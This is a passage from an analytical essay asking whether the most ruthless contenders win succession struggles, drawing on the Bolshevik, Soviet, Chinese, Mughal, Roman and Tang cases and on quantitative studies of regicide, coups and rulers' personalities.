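| Trotsky | Took officers' families hostage and had retreating soldiers shot in the civil war | Called for party elections in 1923 | A Soviet agent murdered him in 1940 |
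| Zinoviev | Said in 1918 that the party must annihilate the tenth of the population it could not win over | Opposed the seizure of power in 1917 | Shot in 1936 |
| Kamenev | Little that stands out | Opposed the seizure of power; tried to curb the secret police | Shot in 1936 |
| Bukharin | Defended executions and forced labour in 1920 as ways to build communism | Wanted peace with the peasants | Shot in 1938 |
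| Stalin | Persecuted army officers and invented plots at Tsaritsyn in 1918 | Supported the New Economic Policy; resisted expelling Trotsky in 1924–25 | Died in power in 1953 |

Trotsky wrote a book, *Terrorism and Communism* (1920), to justify what the Bolsheviks had done, and in 1921 he helped direct the assault on rebellious sailors at the Kronstadt naval base. Anyone ranking these men in 1924 by how much violence they had ordered or defended would probably have put him first. This is partly because he commanded the Red Army, and anyone in that job would have had soldiers shot. But Stalin's violence at Tsaritsyn also took place in wartime, so it would be unfair to excuse only Trotsky's.

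Stalin's moderation dated from before the revolution. Meduza's *Bolshevik politics was warfare* (2023), an interview with the historian Ronald Grigor Suny, describes how Stalin returned to the capital in early 1917 and supported the provisional government, which appalled Lenin. Before the revolution he had often wanted to keep people in the party whom Lenin wanted to drive out. After Lenin's death, he refused when Zinoviev and Kamenev pressed for Trotsky's expulsion, and he later told the 1925 congress that cutting people off was infectious and would lead to bloodletting. The American Scholar's *Persecution Complex*, Gary Saul Morson's review of the first volume of Kotkin's biography, cites the warning about bloodletting as unconscious irony.

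We can't tell how far this was a pose. If Stalin really was fairly moderate in 1925, the contest did not select the most ruthless man. If he was hiding his true character, it selected a ruthless man who could look reasonable, and his ruthlessness would have hurt him if more people had seen it. Either way, he did not win by frightening his colleagues more than his rivals did.

### Could his colleagues have known?

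Kotkin thinks there was much less ruthlessness to see in Stalin in the 1920s than people now assume, and concludes that "Stalin was not Stalin yet". He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Stalin offered his resignation six times between 1923 and 1928, three times in writing and three times orally, and that each time the men around him begged him to stay. Kotkin says Stalin had killed nearly all of them within ten years, so they would surely have let him go if they had known.

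In The American Interest's podcast *Stalin* (2017), Kotkin rejected the idea that childhood experiences formed Stalin's personality and then showed up in his politics. He thinks that building a dictatorship, and holding power of life and death over a whole country, made Stalin what he became, which is an argument for a transformation effect. Lenin's notes left Stalin with a lasting grievance. Then he forced the peasants onto collective farms, which other leading Bolsheviks wanted in principle but thought impossible. They criticised him while millions starved. The deaths do not seem to have troubled him, but he became obsessed with the critics and went after them a few years later.

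The resignations are weaker evidence than they appear. A leader who expects his colleagues to refuse can offer to resign as a test of loyalty, and many of the men who refused owed their careers to Stalin. Some feared that Trotsky would gain if Stalin left. Kotkin also exaggerates how many of them died. Molotov, Voroshilov, Kaganovich and Mikoyan all supported Stalin in the 1920s and outlived him, so keeping him was not obviously a mistake for them.

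His colleagues may also have missed traits that were already there. Reason's *Inside Stalin's Head*, another review of Kotkin, calls Stalin "a consummate dissembler" who played roles and concealed his real thoughts. But his colleagues had plenty of time to observe him. Kamenev had known him for nearly twenty years when they allied against Trotsky.

Suny finds warning signs well before the revolution. In letters and statements, socialists in the Caucasus, including some from the rival Menshevik faction, described the young Stalin as a good organiser but also as manipulative and perhaps untrustworthy. They could not have known what he would become, so their accounts are good evidence that he was already manipulative, but not that he would kill his friends. Suny himself says that Stalin's early traits could have developed in different ways.

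In a popular anecdote, several Bolsheviks were discussing the best thing in the world. Kamenev chose books, another man cognac, a third women, and Stalin revenge on one's enemies. If Stalin said this, his colleagues should have taken it as a warning, but the story may have been invented later, as stories about tyrants often are.

Stalin's conduct at Tsaritsyn is harder to dismiss. *The Leader and the System* (David-Fox, 2016) compares Kotkin's biography with one by the Russian historian Oleg Khlevniuk, and reports that both treat the episode as formative. As a commissar there in 1918, Stalin turned on the army's professional officers and invented conspiracies against the revolution. He used the same method on a vastly larger scale in the 1930s. Kotkin could reply that the civil war was itself an experience of power, and that Stalin later tolerated such specialists for most of the 1920s. Power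 could then still have transformed Stalin, but some of the change would have happened before the struggle began in 1922.

Lenin's notes would be the best evidence that someone saw the danger, but historians disagree about whether all of them are genuine. Kotkin follows the Russian historian V. A. Sakharov, who argued that Lenin's wife Krupskaya, his secretaries and perhaps Trotsky concocted parts of them. Khlevniuk has no doubt that Lenin acted against Stalin in the last weeks Lenin was active. He asks why no leading Bolshevik challenged the notes in the 1920s, and why a man as cunning as Stalin would have let a forgery damage him. David-Fox points out that Kotkin never discusses Sakharov's sympathy for Stalin or two very critical assessments of his book, though David-Fox does not settle the matter. I think Khlevniuk's questions are hard for Kotkin to answer.

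Even if Lenin dictated every word of the notes, he was complaining about Stalin's rudeness and haste, not predicting a massacre. Khlevniuk thinks Lenin was only trying to rebalance power among his deputies, as he often did, and probably did not intend to drive Stalin out of the leadership. If somebody forged the complaint, the forger must have expected other Bolsheviks to believe it, so either way the notes are evidence that Stalin had a reputation for being difficult by 1923.

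According to Morson, Kotkin argues that the chance of any other leader waging war on 100 million peasants was close to zero. If so, power alone cannot explain Stalin's ruthlessness, because Bukharin or Kamenev would not have become another Stalin in the same job. Kotkin grants as much when he says that the job needed a person who was capable of becoming Stalin. The most plausible reading is that holding power greatly worsened a man who was already unusually willing to deceive people and indifferent to their deaths. His colleagues could have seen some of that by 1922, but they could not reasonably have foreseen that he would have most of them shot.

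In the summer of 1928 Bukharin met secretly with Kamenev and, according to Kamenev's surviving notes, compared Stalin to Genghis Khan. By then Stalin already controlled the party, and Bukharin had helped him gain that control.

### The successions to Stalin and Mao

After Stalin's death in 1953, Beria, who had run the secret police, had the most frightening reputation of the contenders and was the first to lose. Although he had suddenly begun to advocate milder policies, his colleagues arrested him in June, with the help of the war hero Marshal Zhukov, and had him shot in December. Shih (2023), in a review of *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, explains that Beria was known as a mass murderer whom nobody could trust. His case is the clearest evidence in Soviet history that a reputation for ruthlessness can make a contender lose a succession struggle. But most of the men who beat him had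 also helped to carry out Stalin's terror.

The book Shih reviewed, by the political scientist Joseph Torigian, compares the struggles after Stalin with those in China after Mao Zedong died in 1976. Many scholars had thought that contenders in such regimes compete for other officials' support by offering better policies or more patronage. Torigian told Kuo in *Elite Power Struggles After Stalin and Mao* that the new evidence points to personal prestige, old antagonisms, manipulation and force. The winners had compromising material about their rivals, bent ambiguous party rules and courted the army and the political police.

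Khrushchev's victory in 1957 illustrates all of these. A majority of the Presidium, as the Politburo was now called, tried to remove him because they thought he was making himself a dictator. Torigian thinks they were right. Khrushchev's allies in the secret police had documents on the roles of Molotov, Kaganovich and Malenkov in Stalin's purges. Khrushchev gave these to Zhukov, now minister of defence, who presented them to an emergency meeting of the Central Committee. Khrushchev had taken part in the purges too, but nobody in a position to use that against him did. Within months Khrushchev had forced Zhukov into retirement.

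In China, within a month of Mao's death, his chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, used soldiers from the leadership's own guard unit to arrest the "Gang of Four", a group of radicals that included Mao's widow, Jiang Qing. Like Beria, they were associated with terror, in their case the Cultural Revolution, Mao's violent campaign against supposed enemies within the party and society. They also had few friends in the army. Torigian argues that they had no plan to replace Hua and expected to share power with him, so they may have been less of a threat than they were reputed to be.

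Hua then lost to Deng Xiaoping. In Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is*, Torigian describes Hua as one of the rare Communist leaders who really believed in consulting his colleagues. Hua held the top posts in the party, the army and the government. But he had joined the revolution later than Deng, who had helped command one of the decisive campaigns of the civil war and had close ties to the generals. Deng went around the party's rules, and once met dozens of people while Hua was abroad. Powerful figures advised Hua to fight back, but he refused because he did not want to put the party through another struggle.

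Hua's case comes closest of all the Communist successions to showing that a leader lost his position because of his scruples, but it is not conclusive, because Torigian thinks Deng might have won anyway. Hua's reputation has also changed with politics. Deng's official history portrayed Hua as a dogmatic follower of Mao. Wemheuer (2024), in a review of *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, wonders whether recent Chinese writing that favours Hua over Deng is connected to Xi Jinping's wish to rewrite the history of the period.

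Reviewers have mostly admired Torigian's book but disputed how far its argument goes. The historian Mary Elise Sarotte finds it convincing in *Stalin, Mao and turbulent transitions in authoritarian regimes* (Engelsberg Ideas). She notes that in January 2017 Torigian used the same reasoning to argue that Xi would face no real constraints if he chose to stay in power, which Xi later did.

Shih agrees that scholars had neglected the men with guns, but he thinks Torigian is too dismissive of institutions. Only a handful of people at the top of each party competed for the leadership. Generals with hundreds of thousands of troops helped others take power but did not try to take it themselves, because they accepted that the party commanded the army. In Rome, by contrast, a general in Zhukov's position could have made himself emperor.

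Wemheuer mainly objects that Torigian underrates disagreements over policy. The radicals in Shanghai had built a workers' militia outside the army's control, which suggests they had serious aims. After their arrest, they had good reason to tell interrogators they had never been ambitious. Deng had reason to keep quiet about his plans until he had won, and in the 1980s he took market reforms much further than Hua had in 1977. If Wemheuer is right, some of Deng's supporters may have wanted his policies rather than a tougher leader.

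Torigian says his account also fits the succession to Lenin, but it fits only partly. Compromising material mattered, since each side dug up the other's old disagreements with Lenin. Armed force did not decide the outcome. Trotsky ran the army until January 1925, never tried to use it, and gave up the post without a fight. He also had enormous prestige, though less among long-standing party members, who remembered that he had joined late.

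Apart from the struggle after Lenin, there were four contests: the removal of Beria in 1953, Khrushchev's victory in 1957, the arrest of the Gang of Four in 1976 and Deng's defeat of Hua. The contenders with the worst reputations for terror lost the first and third. In 1957 both sides had been responsible for killings. Deng's defeat of Hua is the only one in which the more forceful man clearly beat a more scrupulous one. Four contests in two countries, some with the same participants, can't establish a general rule, but they give little support to the idea that the most ruthless contender reliably wins.

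### What happened to the losers

The winners varied widely in how they treated their defeated rivals. Beria's colleagues killed him within a year of Stalin's death. In 1957 Khrushchev sent Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador, Malenkov to run a power station in Kazakhstan and Kaganovich to manage a factory in the Urals. The Gang of Four went to prison after a public trial in 1980–81, at which Jiang Qing and one other received death sentences that the authorities never carried out. Hua lost his main posts but stayed on the Central Committee for another two decades.

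Character can't explain all of this, because Khrushchev helped organise Beria's arrest but spared his own opponents four years later. Beria had commanded the secret police, knew what each of his colleagues had done under Stalin, and might have killed them if he had escaped. Molotov and the others had no armed followers once Zhukov sided with Khrushchev. Killing them would also have revived a practice that everyone at the top had reason to fear. Khrushchev himself benefited from the change in 1964, when his colleagues overthrew him and let him retire on a pension.

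## What do comparisons across many rulers and dynasties show?

The Ottoman, Roman and Bolshevik successions are famous partly because they were violent, so they may give a misleading picture of how people usually come to power. Researchers have collected records of hundreds or thousands of rulers, including many who took office peacefully. These records show that the rules of succession had a large effect on how often subjects overthrew their rulers. It is much harder to tell whether the winners of contests were unusually ruthless, because the records rarely include the losers.

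### Rules of succession and the safety of kings

In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) studied 961 monarchs of 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if his own subjects murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. Some states practised primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherits. In others, the nobles elected a king, usually from the royal family. A few practised agnatic seniority, in which a king's eldest brother inherits before his sons.

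| Rule | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Average age gap between monarch and successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Eldest brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

These figures amount to roughly one deposition per 135 years of rule under primogeniture, 25 years under election and 16 years under seniority.

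Inheritance by the eldest brother fixes who comes next, yet it was at least as dangerous for kings as election. Kokkonen and Sundell's explanation is that a king faces two problems. If he has no clear heir, his supporters expect a struggle when he dies and start preparing for it. But an adult heir of about the king's age may never rule unless he removes the king soon. A young son solves both problems, because he reassures the king's supporters and has time to wait. The shorter Ottoman reigns after the move to the eldest male fit this pattern.

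Kokkonen and Sundell compared periods within each of the twelve states that changed their succession rules, because perhaps only kings who were already secure could impose primogeniture. The risk of deposition was still about two thirds lower under primogeniture than under election. Lasting differences between countries therefore can't explain the gap, but a dynasty might have changed the rule just when it was becoming stronger. Kokkonen and Sundell also counted a new law only if an heir had succeeded under it and kept the throne for a year, which leaves out reforms that failed immediately.

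Primogeniture also seems to have reduced civil war. Opalo (2020), in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, quotes the results of a later study of 28 states over 800 years. That study used only monarchs' natural deaths, because a violent death may be the result of a civil war rather than its cause. Civil war became substantially more likely when a monarch died, but the increase was much smaller where the eldest son inherited.

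None of this shows whether elected kings were crueller than hereditary ones, because a king may be deposed for being cruel, for being weak or because his brother is impatient to rule. The same man might also behave differently under different succession rules. Montesquieu, whom Kokkonen and Sundell cite, thought that possible heirs who expect prison or death if they lose have "a far greater incentive to ambition" than they would if the succession were clear. If he was right, an unclear succession would make princes more dangerous even if it didn't select for dangerous ones.

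Some evidence suggests that older succession rules produced better war leaders than primogeniture did. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* notes that election and inheritance by brothers tended to give a country an adult king who was readier for battle. Kokkonen and Sundell found that primogeniture at first made it more likely that foreign enemies would depose a king, and became an advantage only after two or three centuries. They suggest that inexperienced and inept heirs may explain the early losses. If so, the older rules selected for age and military ability, which are different from ruthlessness.

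### The killing of kings

*Killing Kings* (2011), by the criminologist Manuel Eisner, counts murders rather than depositions. It covers 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. About 22 per cent died violently, including in accidents and battles, and about 15 per cent were murdered. That is roughly one murder for every 100 years of rule, which is very high by modern standards, though Roman emperors died violently far more often. Most of these monarchs were not murdered, so murder can't have been the usual route to a European throne.

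According to the University of Cambridge, murdered kings were most often killed by rivals who wanted to rule. In 969, for example, the general John Tzimiskes and his lover, the empress Theophano, killed the Byzantine emperor Nikephoros II in his bedroom. John became emperor, but first he had to do penance and agree to give up Theophano. Other kings were killed by neighbouring rulers, people with personal grievances or, least often, outsiders such as rioters.

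Murder could win a throne, but Eisner's data cannot show how often it worked, because he counted murdered kings and not failed plots. Suppose that for every man who killed his king and replaced him, nine others tried and died for it. Murder would then be a poor way to gain power, and most of the ruthless contenders would be among the losers, but the list of murdered kings would be the same as if every plot had succeeded.

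The murder rate fell from 1.1 per 100 years of rule in the eleventh century to 0.19 in the eighteenth. Primogeniture spread during the same period, but Kokkonen and Sundell point out that Eisner did not test whether the two were connected. According to counts by the historian Sverre Bagge, reported in EncycloReader, subjects killed about 22 per cent of monarchs between 600 and 1200 but only 6 per cent between 1200 and 1800. Bagge attributes this decline to clearer rules of succession.

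Baten, Keywood and Wamser (2021) found that killings of kings became rarer as states got better at holding or expanding their territory. They could not tell which caused which. Strong states may have restrained violent nobles, and killings of kings may also have weakened states. Killing a king had probably become less useful, since it seems unlikely that ambitious nobles became 80 per cent less ruthless by temperament.

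China was more dangerous for rulers than Europe. Chen and Lin (2026), in *A Quantitative History of Regicide in China*, studied 1,948 rulers of 448 states over nearly three thousand years and found that 35.7 per cent died unnaturally. Their rate of 2.9 deaths per 100 years of rule is not quite comparable with Eisner's, because it includes forced suicides and killings by invading armies. Peasant uprisings caused only 1.4 per cent of these deaths, and relatives, ministers and invaders caused the rest. As in Europe, rulers were safer if they had named a successor.

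Violence against rulers tended to recur in both regions. Chinese rulers were more likely to die unnaturally if their predecessors had, and Kokkonen and Sundell found that a European monarch's risk of deposition was about 80 per cent higher if his own countrymen had overthrown the previous monarch. This may be because men who seized power were ruthless and made more enemies. But a successful coup also shows others that it can be done, and a weak state or a long civil war can bring down several rulers in a row whatever they are like.

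### Leaders who had been rebels

Research on modern leaders comes closer to measuring character, because it uses what they did before they took office. *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam, 2012) examined the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004. The aim was to find which leaders were most likely to start militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

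In a typical year, a former rebel had about a 17 per cent chance of starting a dispute, compared with about 11 per cent for a leader who had never been a rebel. Horowitz and Stam put the increase at 58 per cent, calculated from unrounded figures. It remained when they allowed for recent civil wars, revolutions and irregular entry into office, such as by a coup. However, former rebels were not clearly more likely to start full-scale wars.

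Horowitz and Stam interpret a rebel past as a sign that someone accepts risk. Most rebellions fail, and their leaders often end up in prison or dead, so cautious people tend to avoid rebelling, which is a selection effect at entry. Horowitz and Stam also think that winning a rebellion teaches people that force works, which would be a transformation effect. Their data do not separate the two effects.

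Accepting risk is also different from being ruthless. The former rebels include Mao, but also Charles de Gaulle, who led the French resistance to Nazi Germany from exile. Leaders who had served in a regular army without seeing combat were about as likely to start disputes as former rebels were. A peacetime officer has usually harmed nobody, so ruthlessness would be an odd explanation for his behaviour. Leaders who had seen combat were more aggressive than civilians in highly autocratic states, but not overall. Horowitz and Stam suggest that such states promote violent men while others screen them out, though an autocrat may also have fewer people to stop him.

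To check whether countries were choosing warlike leaders when they expected trouble, Horowitz and Stam looked at leaders who took over in the normal way after their predecessors died naturally. This is a good test because nobody chose when the vacancy would arise, but it leaves out nearly all former rebels, who seldom come to power that way. They later developed this work into a book with Cali Ellis. The book begins with an index that combines many features of a leader's life. *The Experiences That Matter I* (Horowitz, Stam and Ellis, 2015) then examines military service, rebellion, age and education separately.

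### Revolutions and coups

The political scientist Jeff Colgan has studied a narrower group, leaders who came to power through revolutions. Colgan and Weeks (2015), in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, start from earlier findings that revolutions tend to bring particularly aggressive leaders to power, and argue that revolutions also lead to conflict by changing how a country is governed. A revolution may leave one man in charge, with no colleagues who can restrain him. A moderately aggressive leader in that position could do more damage than a very aggressive one who had to win over a committee.

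A revolution can also cause conflict before the new leader does anything. Colgan and Lucas (2017), in *Revolutionary Pathways*, distinguish the effects of the revolution itself from those of the new leader's administration. A revolution upsets existing relationships and leaves other governments unsure what to expect. Iraq, for example, started its war with Iran's revolutionary government by invading in 1980, a year after the revolution. If the leader's character matters, he should remain unusually aggressive years later, when other governments have got used to him.

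Foreign conflict is a poor measure of how a winner treats people at home. Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues looked at this more directly in *Are coups good for democracy?* (2016). They found that coups against autocrats usually led to new dictatorships and more state violence, and only occasionally to democracy. This could mean that coups select for harsh rulers, but rulers who have just taken power by force may also use violence because they have good reason to fear being overthrown the same way.

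Failed coups help to separate these explanations because the ruler stays the same. After soldiers failed to overthrow Turkey's elected president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, in 2016, his government arrested tens of thousands of people. He was already in power before the coup attempt, so the increase in repression must have come from the threat or from the opportunity it gave him. If repression usually rises about as much after failed coups as after successful ones, selection explains little of the increase.

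Evidence from China also suggests that threats matter. *Determinants of political purges in autocracies* (2020) examined purges by emperors who had founded dynasties. They purged more towards the end of their lives, apparently to protect their chosen heirs. An emperor who was simply cruel would have had no reason to wait until he was old. The emperors' relatives tended to receive a milder punishment, losing their titles. Because the study covered only founders, it cannot show whether they purged more than emperors who inherited the throne.

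### Rating the personalities of strongmen

Psychologists usually measure personality with questionnaires, but few autocrats would agree to fill one in. Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, asked experts to rate politicians instead. More than 1,800 scholars rated 157 candidates in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019, with about six raters for each candidate. Nai and Toros compared 14 candidates widely described as autocrats, including Vladimir Putin, Erdoğan and Donald Trump, with the rest.

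The autocrats scored lower on agreeableness and emotional stability, and higher on narcissism, Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people) and psychopathy (here a lack of remorse and concern for others, not a clinical diagnosis). The last two traits are close to what people mean by ruthlessness. The differences remained when Nai and Toros compared the autocrats only with other right-wing candidates. However, the University of Amsterdam (2020) notes that Putin had a slightly different profile and scored relatively high on strategic planning.

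The main problem is that the raters already knew what these politicians had done. Nai and Toros chose the 14 autocrats by reputation, and part of that reputation came from bullying opponents and journalists. On one item, the raters judged whether a candidate was "critical, quarrelsome". An expert who has watched a president attack the press for years will probably say yes, so the rating partly reflects the behaviour that got him classed as an autocrat and cannot show whether he was like that before he had power.

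This problem affects most research in the field. Smith, Hachen and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of research literature*, found 40 studies of narcissism, psychopathy and similar traits in politicians. Of these, 80 per cent relied at least partly on ratings by other people, and only 17.5 per cent involved the politicians themselves. The traits were associated with success in some settings and failure in others.

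Election losers usually survive, so researchers can rate them as well as the winners, which is harder to do with coups. Nai and Toros cite earlier work by Nai, which found that candidates who scored higher on psychopathy tended to win more votes, as did more conscientious ones. This is one of the few direct comparisons of more and less successful contenders. But the experts rated the candidates after the election, and knowing who had won may have made the winner seem bolder or more calculating. Voters also choose differently from soldiers or courtiers, so the result may not apply to violent successions.

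### The Mughal wars of succession

The Mughal emperors, who ruled much of India from the sixteenth century, had an open succession much like the early Ottoman one. In *The Princes of the Mughal Empire* (2012), the historian Munis Faruqui argued that rivalry between princes helped build the empire. A prince needed a large household, money, and allies all over the country, so he spent years recruiting people, including some with no ties to the court. Each generation of princes therefore gave more people a stake in the dynasty. The winner often took his defeated rivals' officers into his own service.

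The best-known contest began in 1657, when the emperor Shah Jahan fell ill. His eldest son, Dara Shukoh, was his favourite and had the highest rank and income. Dara was a scholar who had Hindu scriptures translated into Persian, and many people now remember him as the gentle prince who should have won. His younger brother Aurangzeb defeated him in 1658, imprisoned their father and had Dara executed in 1659.

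Aurangzeb was certainly ruthless. He promised another brother, Murad, a share of the empire in return for his help, but arrested him soon after they had beaten Dara and later had him executed. Like Severus's promise to Albinus, this deceit probably helped him win. But Murad may have been more violent than Aurangzeb before the war's decisive stage. In 1657 Murad killed his finance minister on suspicion of treachery, and his troops plundered the port of Surat to pay for his campaign. He was also rash and trusting, which ruined him.

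Faruqui attributes Dara's defeat more to a lack of allies than to kindness. Dara spent most of his career at court, where he could rely on his father's support, and he offended powerful nobles. Aurangzeb spent much of his in distant provinces and on campaign, where he got to know the commanders he would need. Dara might well have killed his brothers if he had won. Shah Jahan had ordered the deaths of a brother and several other male relatives when he took the throne in 1628, so any winner in 1658 would have known the danger of sparing a rival. Aurangzeb did let some of his nephews live, and married two of them to his daughters.

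The next war, by contrast, went to a prince with a reputation for mildness. When Aurangzeb died in 1707, his eldest surviving son, later called Bahadur Shah, offered to divide the empire with his brothers. Azam refused and died in battle. Kam Bakhsh, the youngest, held out in the south, where he tortured and killed several of his own officers because he suspected them of plotting. His cruelty drove away the people he needed. Most of his troops deserted, and he died of his wounds after a hopeless last fight against Bahadur Shah's forces in 1709.

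Bahadur Shah also had a large army and the treasure at Agra, so mildness was not the only reason he won. But both wars fit Faruqui's view that princes won by attracting and keeping supporters. Aurangzeb did this while deceiving his brother, whereas Bahadur Shah did it without much deceit. Kam Bakhsh's case showed that cruelty towards one's own side could be fatal.

### Which version of the claim can these comparisons test?

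The large datasets bear mainly on the weakest version of the claim, that winners are more ruthless than ordinary people. Even for that version the evidence is indirect, because Horowitz and Stam compared leaders with other leaders, and Nai and Toros compared politicians with other politicians. Their results make it plausible that people who rise through rebellion, or who rule as strongmen, are more aggressive than other people in politics. The studies of kings show how dangerous different succession rules were, but they don't describe the kings' personalities.

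Researchers can't test whether winners are more ruthless than the average contender without information about the losers. Of the large studies, only the ratings of election candidates include losers, and those ratings are the most likely to be distorted by hindsight. The only evidence on the strongest claim, that the most ruthless contender reliably wins, comes from individual histories such as the Mughal wars. Aurangzeb's victory could support that claim, though Murad's record makes this doubtful, and Kam Bakhsh's defeat counts against it.

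A proper test would need many more contests than anyone has studied in this way. If the most ruthless of five contenders won 31 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.3, researchers would need roughly 100 such contests to have a good chance of telling this from luck, and they would have to rank all five contenders correctly in each. European history might provide enough contests, but there is probably too little evidence to rank many of the losers.

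## Did ruthless winners stay ruthless once secure, and did they share?

What a contender did to win power is a poor guide to how he later ruled. Octavian and Li Shimin were both ruthless during the contest and fairly mild afterwards, while other rulers became more repressive the longer they ruled. Most victors also shared much of what they had won, but mainly with people who could have helped overthrow them.

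### Octavian becomes Augustus

Octavian was 18 when assassins killed his great-uncle Julius Caesar, who had adopted him in his will. In November 43 BC he, Mark Antony and Lepidus took joint control of the Roman state and published the proscriptions, lists of citizens whom anyone could kill for a reward. The historian Appian, writing almost two centuries later, wrote that they condemned about 300 senators and 2,000 knights, the next rank down. Some were enemies, and others were listed because they were rich and the three men needed money for a war against Caesar's assassins. The lists included Cicero, who had helped to launch Octavian's career.

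Suetonius says Octavian resisted the proscriptions at first but then pursued them more harshly than his colleagues. When Perugia surrendered in 40 BC, he reportedly told everyone who begged for mercy that they must die. Ten years later, after defeating Antony and Cleopatra, he ordered the deaths of Antony's eldest son and of Caesarion, Cleopatra's teenage son, who she said was Caesar's.

He then ruled alone for more than forty years, taking the name Augustus in 27 BC, and killed far fewer prominent Romans than before. He still executed several men for conspiracy, on evidence that is hard to judge now. But he let Lepidus live out his life in retirement, and he made one of Antony's younger sons consul, though that son later died because of an affair with Augustus's daughter.

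The philosopher Seneca, advising the young Nero on mercy, gave Augustus little credit for becoming milder, because he thought Augustus had merely worn out his cruelty. Age may have played a part, but Augustus's situation had changed at least as much. After 30 BC no rival had an army, and with Egypt's treasure he no longer had to kill people for their estates.

Augustus and his admirers did make his record look better than it was. In the inscription listing his achievements, he never mentions the proscriptions and says he spared every citizen who asked for pardon. Velleius, a loyal historian who had served under Augustus's successor, blamed the proscriptions on Antony and Lepidus and wrote that Octavian had protested in vain. However, some of the worst stories about him in Suetonius probably began as Antony's propaganda. He does seem to have become less ruthless, because even hostile writers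 report nothing like the proscriptions after 30 BC.

### Li Shimin becomes Taizong

Li Shimin's father founded China's Tang dynasty in 618. Li Shimin won many of the battles that secured it, but his elder brother, Li Jiancheng, was the heir. In July 626 Li Shimin ambushed Jiancheng and a younger brother, Yuanji, at a gate of the palace. He shot Jiancheng dead, and one of his officers killed Yuanji. Li Shimin then had all ten of their sons killed. Two months later his father abdicated, and Li Shimin became Emperor Taizong.

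Later Chinese writers treated Taizong's reign, which lasted until 649, as a model of good government. One of his best-known advisers, Wei Zheng, had served Jiancheng and urged him to get rid of the future emperor. Taizong gave Wei Zheng high office anyway and put up with his blunt criticism for 17 years. In 631 Taizong had an official executed in anger, regretted it, and ordered officials to ask him several times to confirm any death sentence. The Tang law code still contained a version of this rule after his death.

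Taizong's sons later competed to succeed him. In 643 he found that the crown prince was plotting a coup, and he demoted and exiled him instead of killing him. The obvious replacement was another son, Li Tai, who was able and ambitious. Taizong evidently did not want the next succession to resemble his own, and he chose the milder Li Zhi, explaining that Li Zhi would let both brothers live.

He was not always gentle. In the same year he forced another son, who had rebelled, to kill himself, and in 645 he began a costly and unsuccessful war in Korea. Wei Zheng had already complained in 639 of ten ways the emperor had slipped from his early standards, such as growing extravagant and listening less.

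By custom, emperors did not read what the court historians wrote about them. Taizong kept asking to see his record, and in the early 640s his minister Fang Xuanling gave him an edited version. Taizong told the historians to describe the ambush plainly. He also gave them a justification for it, comparing himself to the Duke of Zhou, an ancient regent who had put down his treacherous brothers for the good of the state.

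The official histories therefore admit the killings but justify them by portraying Jiancheng and Yuanji as dissolute schemers who had tried to poison Li Shimin. They also credit Li Shimin with planning the revolt that founded the dynasty, but a diary of the revolt by Wen Daya, who took part in it, gives much more credit to Li Shimin's father and Jiancheng. The best-known account of Taizong's conversations with his ministers is also suspect, though Wei Zheng's career would be hard to invent. Its compiler put it together decades later as a lesson for other emperors and had little reason to include Taizong's lapses.

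These two cases can't show how often ruthless winners become milder. Augustus and Taizong are famous partly because the change was so striking.

### Why other rulers got worse

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, try to explain the opposite pattern, in which dictators become more repressive and make worse decisions. They add an adviser to their earlier model, in which rulers execute or spare their rivals. In each period the ruler may be vulnerable, and only the adviser has any information about it. If the adviser warns of danger, the ruler can adopt a safe policy, at some sacrifice, and survive. If the adviser hides the danger and it is real, the ruler falls and the new ruler rewards the adviser.

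Competent advisers are more dangerous to the ruler because they can better tell when betrayal will work. Suppose a ruler is vulnerable 30 per cent of the time, and an adviser caught lying suffers a punishment four times his wage. If an adviser reads the signs correctly 90 per cent of the time and sees danger, there is a 79 per cent chance that the danger is real. By the model's formula, he will then betray the ruler for any reward above 2.3 times his wage. For an adviser who is right only 60 per cent of the time, the chance is 39 per cent, so he stays loyal unless the reward exceeds 8.8 times his wage.

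A ruler who expects a quiet exile if he falls can risk appointing a clever adviser, but a known killer can expect execution, so he settles for a loyal adviser who is less able. He therefore makes more mistakes as well as killing more rivals. Egorov told Kellogg Insight, in *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023), that Vladimir Putin's economic policies were relatively sound in his first term, but that by 2022 a few "yes-men" were making the decisions with him. In Spain, by contrast, Francisco Franco brought in able economic reformers in 1957–59, after repression had fallen sharply.

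The formal model supports only part of Egorov's description of a ruler whom bad advice makes steadily more paranoid. It records whether a ruler has ever repressed anyone, not how often, so only a ruler's first execution does any damage. A custom of mercy can also survive in the model, and rulers who follow it keep competent advisers. Egorov and Sonin give Mexico as an example alongside Venezuela, since 17 of Mexico's 54 leaders in the nineteenth century held the office more than once.

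In this model, rulers repress only out of fear, which suggests a way to tell insecurity from settled cruelty. An insecure ruler should become milder once his rivals are gone or someone offers him a safe retirement, while a cruel one should carry on. By this test, much of the killing by Augustus and Taizong came from insecurity. Stalin, however, had his old rivals shot years after they had lost all power. This fits Kotkin's view that ruling had changed him, but it could also reflect cruelty or groundless fear.

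Augustus and Taizong also fit the model poorly. Both had killed rivals, so the model predicts that they would prefer weak advisers. Yet Augustus relied for decades on Agrippa, a better general than he was, and Taizong kept Wei Zheng. In the model, a new challenger soon appears and rewards traitors, but for much of these two reigns an adviser who wanted to change sides had no challenger to join.

### How many supporters does a ruler need?

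The selectorate theory of Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, in *The Logic of Political Survival*, instead explains rulers' behavior by the number of people they have to keep happy, known as the winning coalition. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler and might be asked to join that coalition. The ruler can reward the coalition with private goods, such as cash and estates, which only its members receive, or with public goods, such as clean water and peace, which everyone enjoys.

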